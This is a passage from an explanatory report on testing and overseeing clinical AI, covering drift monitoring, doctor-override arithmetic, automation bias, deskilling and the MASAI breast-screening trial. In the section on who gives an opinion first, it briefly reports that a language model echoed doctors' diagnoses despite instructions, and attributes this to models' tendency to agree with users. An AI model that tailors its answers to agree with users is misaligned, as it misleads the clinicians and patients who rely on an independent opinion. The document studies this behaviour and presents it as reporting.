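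The silent period may also be the last chance to measure accuracy before alerts influence the result. Once staff see alerts, they may order more cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. An alert can therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. The 2026 sepsis study took place after launch, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the score's measured accuracy. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that any distortion was small.

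Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had problems in use that a test on stored photographs would not have revealed. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used it at eleven clinics in Thailand. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs from the first six months as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken, which made it harder to photograph the retina clearly. When the system couldn't grade a photograph, the clinic had to refer the patient to a specialist, which could mean a long journey for somebody with healthy eyes. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting for results.

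Researchers in Thailand continued testing the system, with more safeguards. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022), retina specialists checked every image after the software had read it. Among 7,651 patients, the system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, including some whose photographs the software couldn't grade and some with poor eyesight. A health service planning to use the system would need to know the referral rate as well as the accuracy, because it needs enough specialists to see the referred patients.

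### Watching for drift after launch

A system that passes every test can become less accurate later, even if nobody changes it. Researchers call this drift. It can happen when the mix of patients changes. In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and caused false alarms. A new scanner may also produce images unlike those in the training data, or an update to the record software may move a blood result to a field that the system doesn't read.

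*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked four systems at a large Russian health care organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four got worse, although nobody changed the models or their thresholds. In the first six months, the sepsis model's AUC fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, but its calibration slope, ideally 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Later the AUC dropped to 0.75 and the slope to 0.69. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. With a fixed threshold, that can change how many patients trigger an alert.

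A hospital that watched only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. Checking calibration also involves a delay, because calculating it requires outcomes. Outcomes took 3 to 14 days to arrive for the sepsis model and 2 to 8 weeks for a model that helped with diagnosis in outpatient clinics.

A hospital can see missing inputs and late data straight away. In the Russian systems, both generally worsened before or alongside calibration, and they tracked its decline much more closely than changes in patients' age or sex did. The gaps were often in recent pulse and temperature readings, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. This single-author study covered four unnamed systems at one organisation, and it can't prove that the missing data caused the decline. Still, missing data are easy to monitor, and a hospital would want to fix them anyway.

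The number of alerts is another early signal. The invented hospital expects 18 a day at its higher threshold, or 126 a week. By chance alone, the weekly total would usually vary between about 104 and 148. If there are only 80 alerts in a week, someone should check whether a data feed has broken, though the low count doesn't prove that the system is failing. Hospitals can also track the share of rejected images, the average score for each scanner, and how staff respond to alerts.

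### When the supplier changes a language model

A hospital that uses a language model over the internet may have less control over changes to it. The supplier can replace the model or withdraw the old version even if the hospital's own instructions stay the same. A newer model can be better in general but worse at a particular job, as GPT-5.5 was on Microsoft's hard cases when it worked without the panel. The hospital therefore can't rely on its earlier local results and needs to test the new version before clinicians use it.

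The hospital can ask for a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes. It can also keep a private set of, say, 200 local cases with agreed answers and run each new version on them several times, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The total score isn't enough, because it doesn't show which answers changed. If the old version got 160 cases right and the new one gets 164, the new version might have corrected 18 answers and got 14 others wrong that the old version had right. A doctor should read those 14, because one could be a missed heart attack, which matters more than several extra correct diagnoses of a rash.

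### How many hospitals do these checks

The best figures come from a 2024 survey of American hospitals, which the federal health IT office (ONC) analysed in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025). Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after launch. Fewer had checked all or most of their models (71% for accuracy and 57% for bias), though both shares had risen since 2023. Another 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had checked accuracy at all.

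Using the same survey, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three kinds of check on most or all of them, while 32.6% did none of the three on most of their models. According to ONC, small and independent hospitals were less likely to test for accuracy and bias. They are also less likely to have staff who could do the testing.

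Surveys from 2026 provide weaker evidence. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports interviews with 27 American health care leaders. Of those whose organisations had bought AI tools, 92% said they evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated place to run tests. They also disagreed about what "validation" meant, with some using it to mean checking that a tool fitted into daily work. Black Book Research's *New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (2026), a press release issued jointly with an AI consultancy, reports that 75% of organisations did no routine monitoring for drift. This figure and the federal figure of 79% may both be accurate despite seeming to conflict, because a hospital that re-examined one model once could truthfully give both answers.

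If nobody does these checks, the doctor reading the output is the main protection against a badly performing system. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop* that doctors can't be relied on for this, because they are short of time and often can't see how the software reached its answer. Doctors also see one patient at a time, so if a system's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, each missed case may look like an ordinary miss. Only someone counting across hundreds of patients would notice the fall.

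## Designing the doctor's review

A hospital that keeps a doctor in charge of every decision expects the doctor to catch the system's mistakes, but the doctor can also add mistakes by rejecting correct outputs. If the system is more accurate than the doctor, the added mistakes can outnumber the ones the doctor catches, and the two together then do worse than the system alone.

### When an override helps

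Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall a woman for more tests. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. With only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one. Suppose the doctor overrides a share *o* of all outputs, and a share *p* of those overrides is right. The corrected errors amount to *o* × *p* of all cases and the new errors to *o* × (1 − *p*), so:

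Change in accuracy = *op* − *o*(1 − *p*) = *o*(2*p* − 1)

A doctor's overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right, however good the doctor is in general. For example, a system might be right in 90 of 100 cases, with the doctor overriding it in ten. If four of the overrides are right, the doctor corrects four errors and introduces six, so 88 of the final decisions are right. If seven are right, the total rises to 94.

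Suppose the doctor alone is right in 80% of cases, the system is right in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. The system is right and the doctor wrong in 18% of cases, while the doctor is right and the system wrong in 8%. A doctor who always kept their own opinion would be right in only 8 of every 26 disagreements, and accuracy would drop from 90% to 80%. To improve on the system, the doctor has to accept its answer in most disagreements and overrule it only for a particular reason, such as a fact about the patient that the system never received.

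Better systems make the doctor's job even harder. If the system is right in 98 of 100 cases and the doctor overrides it in ten, at most two of the overrides can be right. Even if two are, the other eight replace correct diagnoses with wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 92%.

A language model that suggests a diagnosis has many possible answers, so an override can also replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. The doctor's net effect on accuracy therefore depends on the number of errors the doctor corrects minus the number of right answers the doctor changes to wrong ones.

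The formula also gives a missed disease and a false alarm equal weight. To weigh them differently, let *M* be the harm from missing a disease and *F* the harm from a false alarm. The two directions of override then need different success rates:

- A doctor who dismisses a flag avoids *F* when right and causes *M* when wrong, so these overrides do more good than harm if *p* is above *M* ÷ (*M* + *F*).
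- A doctor who flags a patient whom the system cleared avoids *M* when right and causes *F* when wrong, so here *p* only has to be above *F* ÷ (*M* + *F*).

If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, dismissals have to be right more than 91% of the time to do more good than harm, while added flags have to be right only a little more than 9% of the time. A doctor who adds many flags can therefore lower overall accuracy and still help patients.

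In PRAIM, the German breast screening study, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal. Of these women, 20 had cancer, so about 1% of the overrides were right. The recalls did more good than harm only if missing a cancer is more than 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Some people would accept that ratio and others wouldn't, and measuring accuracy can't show who is right.

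### Doctors working with a more accurate system

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt that the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

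The 92% is the share of points earned, not the share of cases diagnosed correctly. Of the 19 points for each case, 12 were for listing findings for and against three possible diseases, and only four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from writing fuller lists. Still, the doctors gained almost nothing from using the same model. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have needed training in how to prompt it, but the trial did not test that.

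Similar results had already turned up in many fields. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

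Two of the pooled tasks show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that whether people can tell when to trust the AI depends on how good they are at the task themselves. This fits the formula, since *p* depends on recognising which outputs are wrong.

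Whether a hospital should worry if doctors using the AI do worse than the AI alone depends on its alternatives. If it can't let the AI act alone, for legal or safety reasons, the relevant comparison is with doctors working unaided, and AI usually improved on their results.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients, with or without the predictions of a 2019 system and with or without the patient's history. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists, so the study measures agreement with experts. The system's AUC of 0.85 put it ahead of 78% of the radiologists.

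Seeing the system's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the system's but did not improve their average performance. Seeing the patient's history, which the system lacked, improved their performance slightly. The predictions made no difference on average because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. They helped when the system was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when the system was unsure or when the radiologist had already confidently ruled the disease out.

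Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the system's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner would set *b* and *d* to 1 and would count the system's prediction only for what it adds to the radiologist's own reading. The radiologists instead gave the system too little weight (*b* was smaller than *d*) and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

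Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, or odds of 1:1. The system's prediction rests mostly on the same shadow, so it should multiply the odds by only 1.2, which raises the chance to 55%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as fresh evidence counts the shadow twice, triples the odds and arrives at 75%. Giving the prediction half weight lowers that to 63%, which is still too high.

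Underweighting the AI's prediction could not by itself make a decision worse than having no AI, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. Counting the same evidence twice, however, can move a radiologist too far and lead to a wrong decision. The possible gain from combining the two was modest, since an ideal combination would have had an AUC of 0.88, against 0.85 for the system alone. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the system alone. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, has also argued elsewhere for dividing cases between the two.

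### Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output when your own judgement would have been right. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting an output that was right. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, warns about both. The same doctor can make both mistakes in one session.

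In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
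|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

People quote the last column, but the middle column also shows that radiologists gave a wrong answer about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right. The suggestions alone were right for 28 of the 40 test mammograms. At the rates in the table, inexperienced radiologists would get about 25 right, because they would reject more correct suggestions than they would fix wrong ones. The most experienced would do about as well as the suggestions alone.

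These figures probably exaggerate the danger in practice. In the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was simulated, that it erred far more often than products in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly without one.

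Experience also helped in a small 2025 experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked 20 cases for aneurysms (bulges in arteries), with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI.

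A system can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The researchers had put many AI errors in the test set, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result gives hospitals reason to doubt that their doctors will find whatever the software doesn't mark.

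Training doctors about AI doesn't reliably prevent the problem. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Half could consult a language model whose advice contained serious errors in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who got unaltered advice. All 44 had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

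Doctors can be more suspicious of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader followed either a human or an AI first reader. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because its threshold was badly set and it raised more false alarms than the human readers did. The second readers' greater vigilance was not enough to make up for this.

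### Losing the skill to check

Even a careful reviewer may get worse at the task after using a system for a long time. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the live video. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software, compared with 40.4% without it.

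In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined how experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after it had come into routine use. Their study covered 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies by 19 doctors. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

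The dispute is over whether AI caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and Sánchez argues that a seasonal effect, a change in the mix of patients or some other trend could be responsible. But the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had measured. Something they did not measure would have had to reduce detection by about a fifth within a few months, which is possible but would also need explaining. Three months is too short to show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were just paying less attention when the software was off.

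A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare how both groups perform without it. Until someone runs that study, the Polish result is a good reason to check doctors' unassisted performance occasionally, but not to avoid the software. If a clinic saw both the gain from the randomised trial and the loss from Poland, the gain would outweigh the loss once the clinic used AI in more than about 30% of its colonoscopies.

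### Who gives an opinion first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better way of working with AI would help doctors. It used the same six cases and marking scheme as Goh and colleagues, with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 given detailed instructions. The system analysed the case, set its conclusions beside the doctor's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. One group of 27 doctors saw the system's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers.

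| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with usual resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) |

Doctors did better with either arrangement than with the usual resources. Neither arrangement was significantly better than the other overall, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points and could have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

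The benefit of AI is less certain than the table suggests. The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors who went on to consult the AI. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the seven-point gain could come from thinking again. Everett and colleagues credit their design for succeeding where the earlier trial failed, but practice may explain some of the difference, since 39% of their doctors used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier trial.

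In the trial, the doctor's answers also influenced the language model's second opinion, even though the model had been told to ignore them. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. Language models tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on ratings from people who like agreement. A hospital can avoid this influence by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's opinion, and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

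For scans, the case for the doctor going first is stronger. A radiologist who has already searched the whole image can't skip an area because the software left it unmarked. PRAIM's safety net had the radiologist go first. This order takes longer, though in Everett's trial the difference was only about a minute per case and could have been due to chance. It also gives the hospital a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the output. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the output changed anything.

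Some screening programmes have the software and a radiologist read images separately, with another person settling disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) examined this arrangement in Britain, including the human arbitration. Arbitration takes work, and in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study the number of cases needing it rose by 38%.

### What to show the doctor

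Showing doctors how confident the system is may not reduce automation bias. According to RSNA, Dratsch recommended displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities, and uncertain predictions made their decisions worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from displaying confidence across their pooled experiments.

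It may be better to hide uncertain outputs altogether, as PRAIM's software did. Agarwal's results support this, though they come from comparing different kinds of case, not from a trial that hid uncertain outputs from some doctors. But a doctor who gets no output may take that as reassurance, as the readers in the eye-tracking study seem to have done. The screen should at least distinguish "no assessment" from "nothing found".

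Explanations have a mixed record as well. Many are approximations that a second program computes after the prediction, and Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, describes an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Chiara Farronato in which doctors who got a lot of accurate information about the model's recommendation did better than the model alone. Doctors did worse than the model when they got only a little accurate information, or a lot of information that was only partly accurate.

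Explanations may help only if doctors can find out whether the system was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and found that participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of 74. With explanations but no such feedback, humans and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the interval for that figure includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them might explain the result.

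Feedback is also harder to give in a hospital than in a laboratory, because the correct diagnosis may take months to confirm or may never be confirmed. A department could still hold a monthly session to review cases where the doctor and the system disagreed and a biopsy or later scan has since settled the diagnosis.

The form of the output may matter more than any explanation of it. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez offers this difference as a hypothesis for why AI has helped doctors find cancers and adenomas in large trials but did not help in Goh's. His review does not include Everett's trial, which suggests that a better layout can help with written cases too. If a model cites the blood result behind each claim, the doctor can at least verify that result quickly.

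### Time, test cases and records

Doctors spent about nine minutes on each case in Goh's trial and ten to twelve in Everett's, far more time than many reviewers will get. A hospital that expects a doctor to approve a drafted plan in one minute can't assume the doctor will catch as much. There is little direct evidence on workload limits, but a department can time some careful reviews and set its quota from those. If a proper check takes four minutes, a doctor can review at most 45 cases in a three-hour session.

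Extra work can also bias the doctor's decision. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a specialist who examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and thinks it is a harmless cyst, while the software flags it as probable cancer. Agreeing leads straight to a biopsy, while disagreeing means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and accepting the risk of having been wrong. Asking for a reason only when the doctor disagrees makes this bias worse, so it would be fairer to ask for a brief reason whether the doctor agrees or disagrees, at least for a sample of cases.

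To find out whether doctors catch the AI's errors, a hospital can slip in old cases with known answers and deliberately wrong AI outputs. A 2026 experiment on breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, provides a way to score the responses. It counted a response as automation bias if the trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This somewhat overstates the bias, because a trainee might have made the same mistake unaided. To measure how often that happens, the hospital can give the same cases, without the AI outputs, to other doctors of similar experience.

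Too much disease among the test cases may lead doctors to flag more scans, as in an enriched reader study. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) investigates this concern with a test set in which half the women had cancer. The review also needs enough test cases to estimate how often doctors catch errors. A doctor who catches eight of ten planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about half to nearly all, so it makes more sense to judge a department than an individual. Staff must also be able to remove every planted case before it reaches a real patient's record.

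Override logs measure what happens in real work. A useful log records the doctor's first opinion, the system's output, the final decision, the reason for any change and, later, the outcome. The reasons matter because similar changes can have different causes. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees who changed a rating after seeing the AI's output gave various reasons, including that it had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. The software is meant to help doctors notice findings they overlooked, but extra confidence without a second look at the image is a warning sign.

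With outcomes in the log, a hospital can estimate *p*, but it needs many overrides to do so. If 30 of 50 overrides were right, the true share could be from 46% to 72%, so the overrides might be helping or hurting. With 120 right out of 200, the range narrows to 53–67%. The hospital should calculate *p* separately for dismissed flags and added ones, because they need different success rates. Dismissed flags are harder to judge, since a patient whom the doctor sends home may never have the test that would show who was right.

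The log also misses every case in which the doctor accepted a wrong output, because it records only disagreements. Somebody has to recheck a random sample of agreements to find those cases. A very low override rate may mean that a department's system is excellent or that its doctors have stopped checking.

### Whether the doctor is a safeguard

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call this a flawed solution and doubt that busy doctors can reliably catch a system's errors. Experiments support that doubt. In several studies, radiologists followed wrong outputs, and those with the least experience followed them most.

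Review can improve with better arrangements than those the experiments tested. Everett's doctors did better with a system designed for joint work, and Berger and colleagues argue that most studies never gave people a chance to learn when to trust the AI. But neither point shows that review can be relied on. In Everett's trial, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the doctor-first cases after the doctor consulted the AI and fell in 12.

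Another reply is that the doctor has information the system lacks. Agarwal found that radiologists' readings improved when they had the patient's history, and a doctor can examine the patient at the bedside, which no language model can do. This advantage will shrink as hospitals feed more of the record into their systems. It is strongest where the doctor has met the patient, and weakest where a radiologist or supervising doctor has only the same file as the software.

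Price, a law professor, adds that accuracy is only one reason to keep a doctor involved. Patients may want somebody who puts their interests ahead of the system's average performance, or may find it undignified to have a machine decide about them. Doctors may want to keep control to protect their jobs and standing. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy for either of the patients' reasons, but it should then say so rather than defend the review as a way of catching errors.

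Price also warns against designing systems around an expert with plenty of time. AI may be most valuable where no such expert is available and the reviewer is a junior doctor or a nurse. A review process that works for senior radiologists at a university hospital needs testing again with these less specialized reviewers before a clinic relies on it.

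## Measuring whether patients do better

Hospitals can adopt diagnostic software widely before anyone knows whether it helps patients. From the late 1990s, American breast clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. Large studies of everyday practice by Fenton and colleagues (2007) and Lehman and colleagues (2015) later found that CAD had not made mammography more accurate.

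An experiment from 2003 suggests a reason. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers at prior negative screening mammograms*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD. Of these, 31 were screening mammograms that doctors had called normal in women whose cancer surfaced later. With CAD, the radiologists spotted an average of 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%. If radiologists' suspicion follows bell curves, as analysts usually assume, both pairs of figures lie on almost the same ROC curve, so the radiologists could have got much the same result by lowering their own threshold for recalling a woman. CAD marked 82% of the mammograms without cancer, so a mark was very weak evidence of cancer.

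A system can detect more disease without making patients healthier. A tumour may grow too slowly to ever cause trouble, or may already have spread so far that finding it a few months earlier makes no difference. Some patients never get treatment for what the doctor found. Survival figures can hide this lack of benefit. A woman who will die in 2035 survives for five years if doctors diagnose her cancer in 2030 and for seven if they diagnose it in 2028, though she lives no longer. The most reliable way to avoid this error is to assign people at random to the new method or the old one, then compare what happens to everyone in both groups.

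### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, appears to be the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening supported by software called Transpara. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read those scoring 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

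The radiologists could see the score from the start. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) wanted it to make them slower to recall women at low risk and more alert with women at high risk. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to reveal these marks only at the end of their reading. The team's paper, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reports the cancers found and the work involved.

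The software labelled about 1% of mammograms as extra high risk. The radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%, so they were evidently not just following the software.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added two years of follow-up results.

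| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

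Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The confidence interval for the rise in detection runs from 9% to 51%, so the software very probably helped them find more, though the size of the gain is uncertain. Among the first 80,033 women, the rise was about 20%, which Sánchez notes was not statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have become better at working with the software as the trial went on, but chance could also explain the difference between the two results.

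### What the 12% difference in interval cancers means

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening round that did not detect it, either before the next round or within two years of the woman's last round. Some are visible tumours that the radiologist overlooked, and others grew later. These cancers tend to be aggressive, so their number is a better measure of women's health than the number found at screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality", but the trial has not yet shown whether fewer women die.

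The rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, a ratio of 0.88, but the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. If the software made no difference, a trial of this size would still show a gap at least this large about four times in ten.

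MASAI was a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 20%, so the AI arrangement would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates lay below 1.20. It passed narrowly. The result shows that AI-supported reading is unlikely to raise the interval cancer rate by more than about 18%, or roughly 0.3 extra cases per 1,000 women. It does not show that AI lowers the rate, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* and several other reports of the trial claim a 12% reduction.

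That headline also mentions aggressive and advanced cancers. The AI group had 38 interval cancers that were larger than 20 millimetres or otherwise locally advanced, compared with 48 in the other group. It had 43 interval cancers of the faster-growing types, compared with 59. These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively, and numbers this small could easily differ by chance.

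A non-inferior result is still useful to a screening programme that is short of radiologists, because it gives good reason to think the programme can drop most second readings without missing more cancers. It gives much weaker support to a programme that has enough radiologists and wants to promise women fewer late diagnoses.

The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but its value depends on whether the extra cancers found at screening mattered. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers raises it even if the extra ones are harmless. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers but had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

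### Whether the extra cancers mattered

Overdiagnosis means finding a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. It differs from a false positive, which further tests can correct. A pathologist looking at an overdiagnosed tumour sees cancer, so the patient may go through surgery and radiotherapy she didn't need. Nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed, so researchers estimate how often it happens by comparing groups.

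Because MASAI assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Radiologists found 76 more in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer surfaced there over the next two years. That leaves 65 more diagnoses in the AI group, a gap that chance would produce about one time in fifty. Without the software, some of those cancers would presumably have appeared later, at the next screening or after it, and others might never have appeared. Later screening rounds should help separate the two. If the software mostly brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find, particularly advanced ones.

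Until then, the best evidence is the type of cancer found. Of the 76 extra cancers in MASAI, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ (still confined to where they started). In situ cancers made up a smaller share of the extra cases than in PRAIM, where they were more than half. None of MASAI's extra cases of ductal carcinoma in situ were low-grade, the kind most likely to be harmless, and 12 were high-grade. Radiologists using AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group.

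The results for invasive cancers are less clear. The largest increase was in grade I tumours, the least aggressive, with 100 cases in the AI group and 67 in the other. When the first MASAI results came out in 2023, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that a similar mix of grades and types in both groups would lessen fears of overdiagnosis. The mix was fairly similar, with grade I tumours making up 37% of invasive cancers with AI and 31% without it. This reduces the concern about overdiagnosis but doesn't rule it out.

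In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a panel goes further and says the extra cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But that description can fit either an overdiagnosed tumour or a dangerous one caught early. The panel may be right that most of the extra cancers were worth finding, but MASAI can't yet show what proportion were.

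It is also unclear how far the results apply elsewhere. Breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial tested one AI system on one type of machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading to eliminate.

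Danish data offer some support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's national programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. However, the comparison was not randomised, and the rise in detection may partly reflect overdiagnosis.

### Language models in Kenyan clinics

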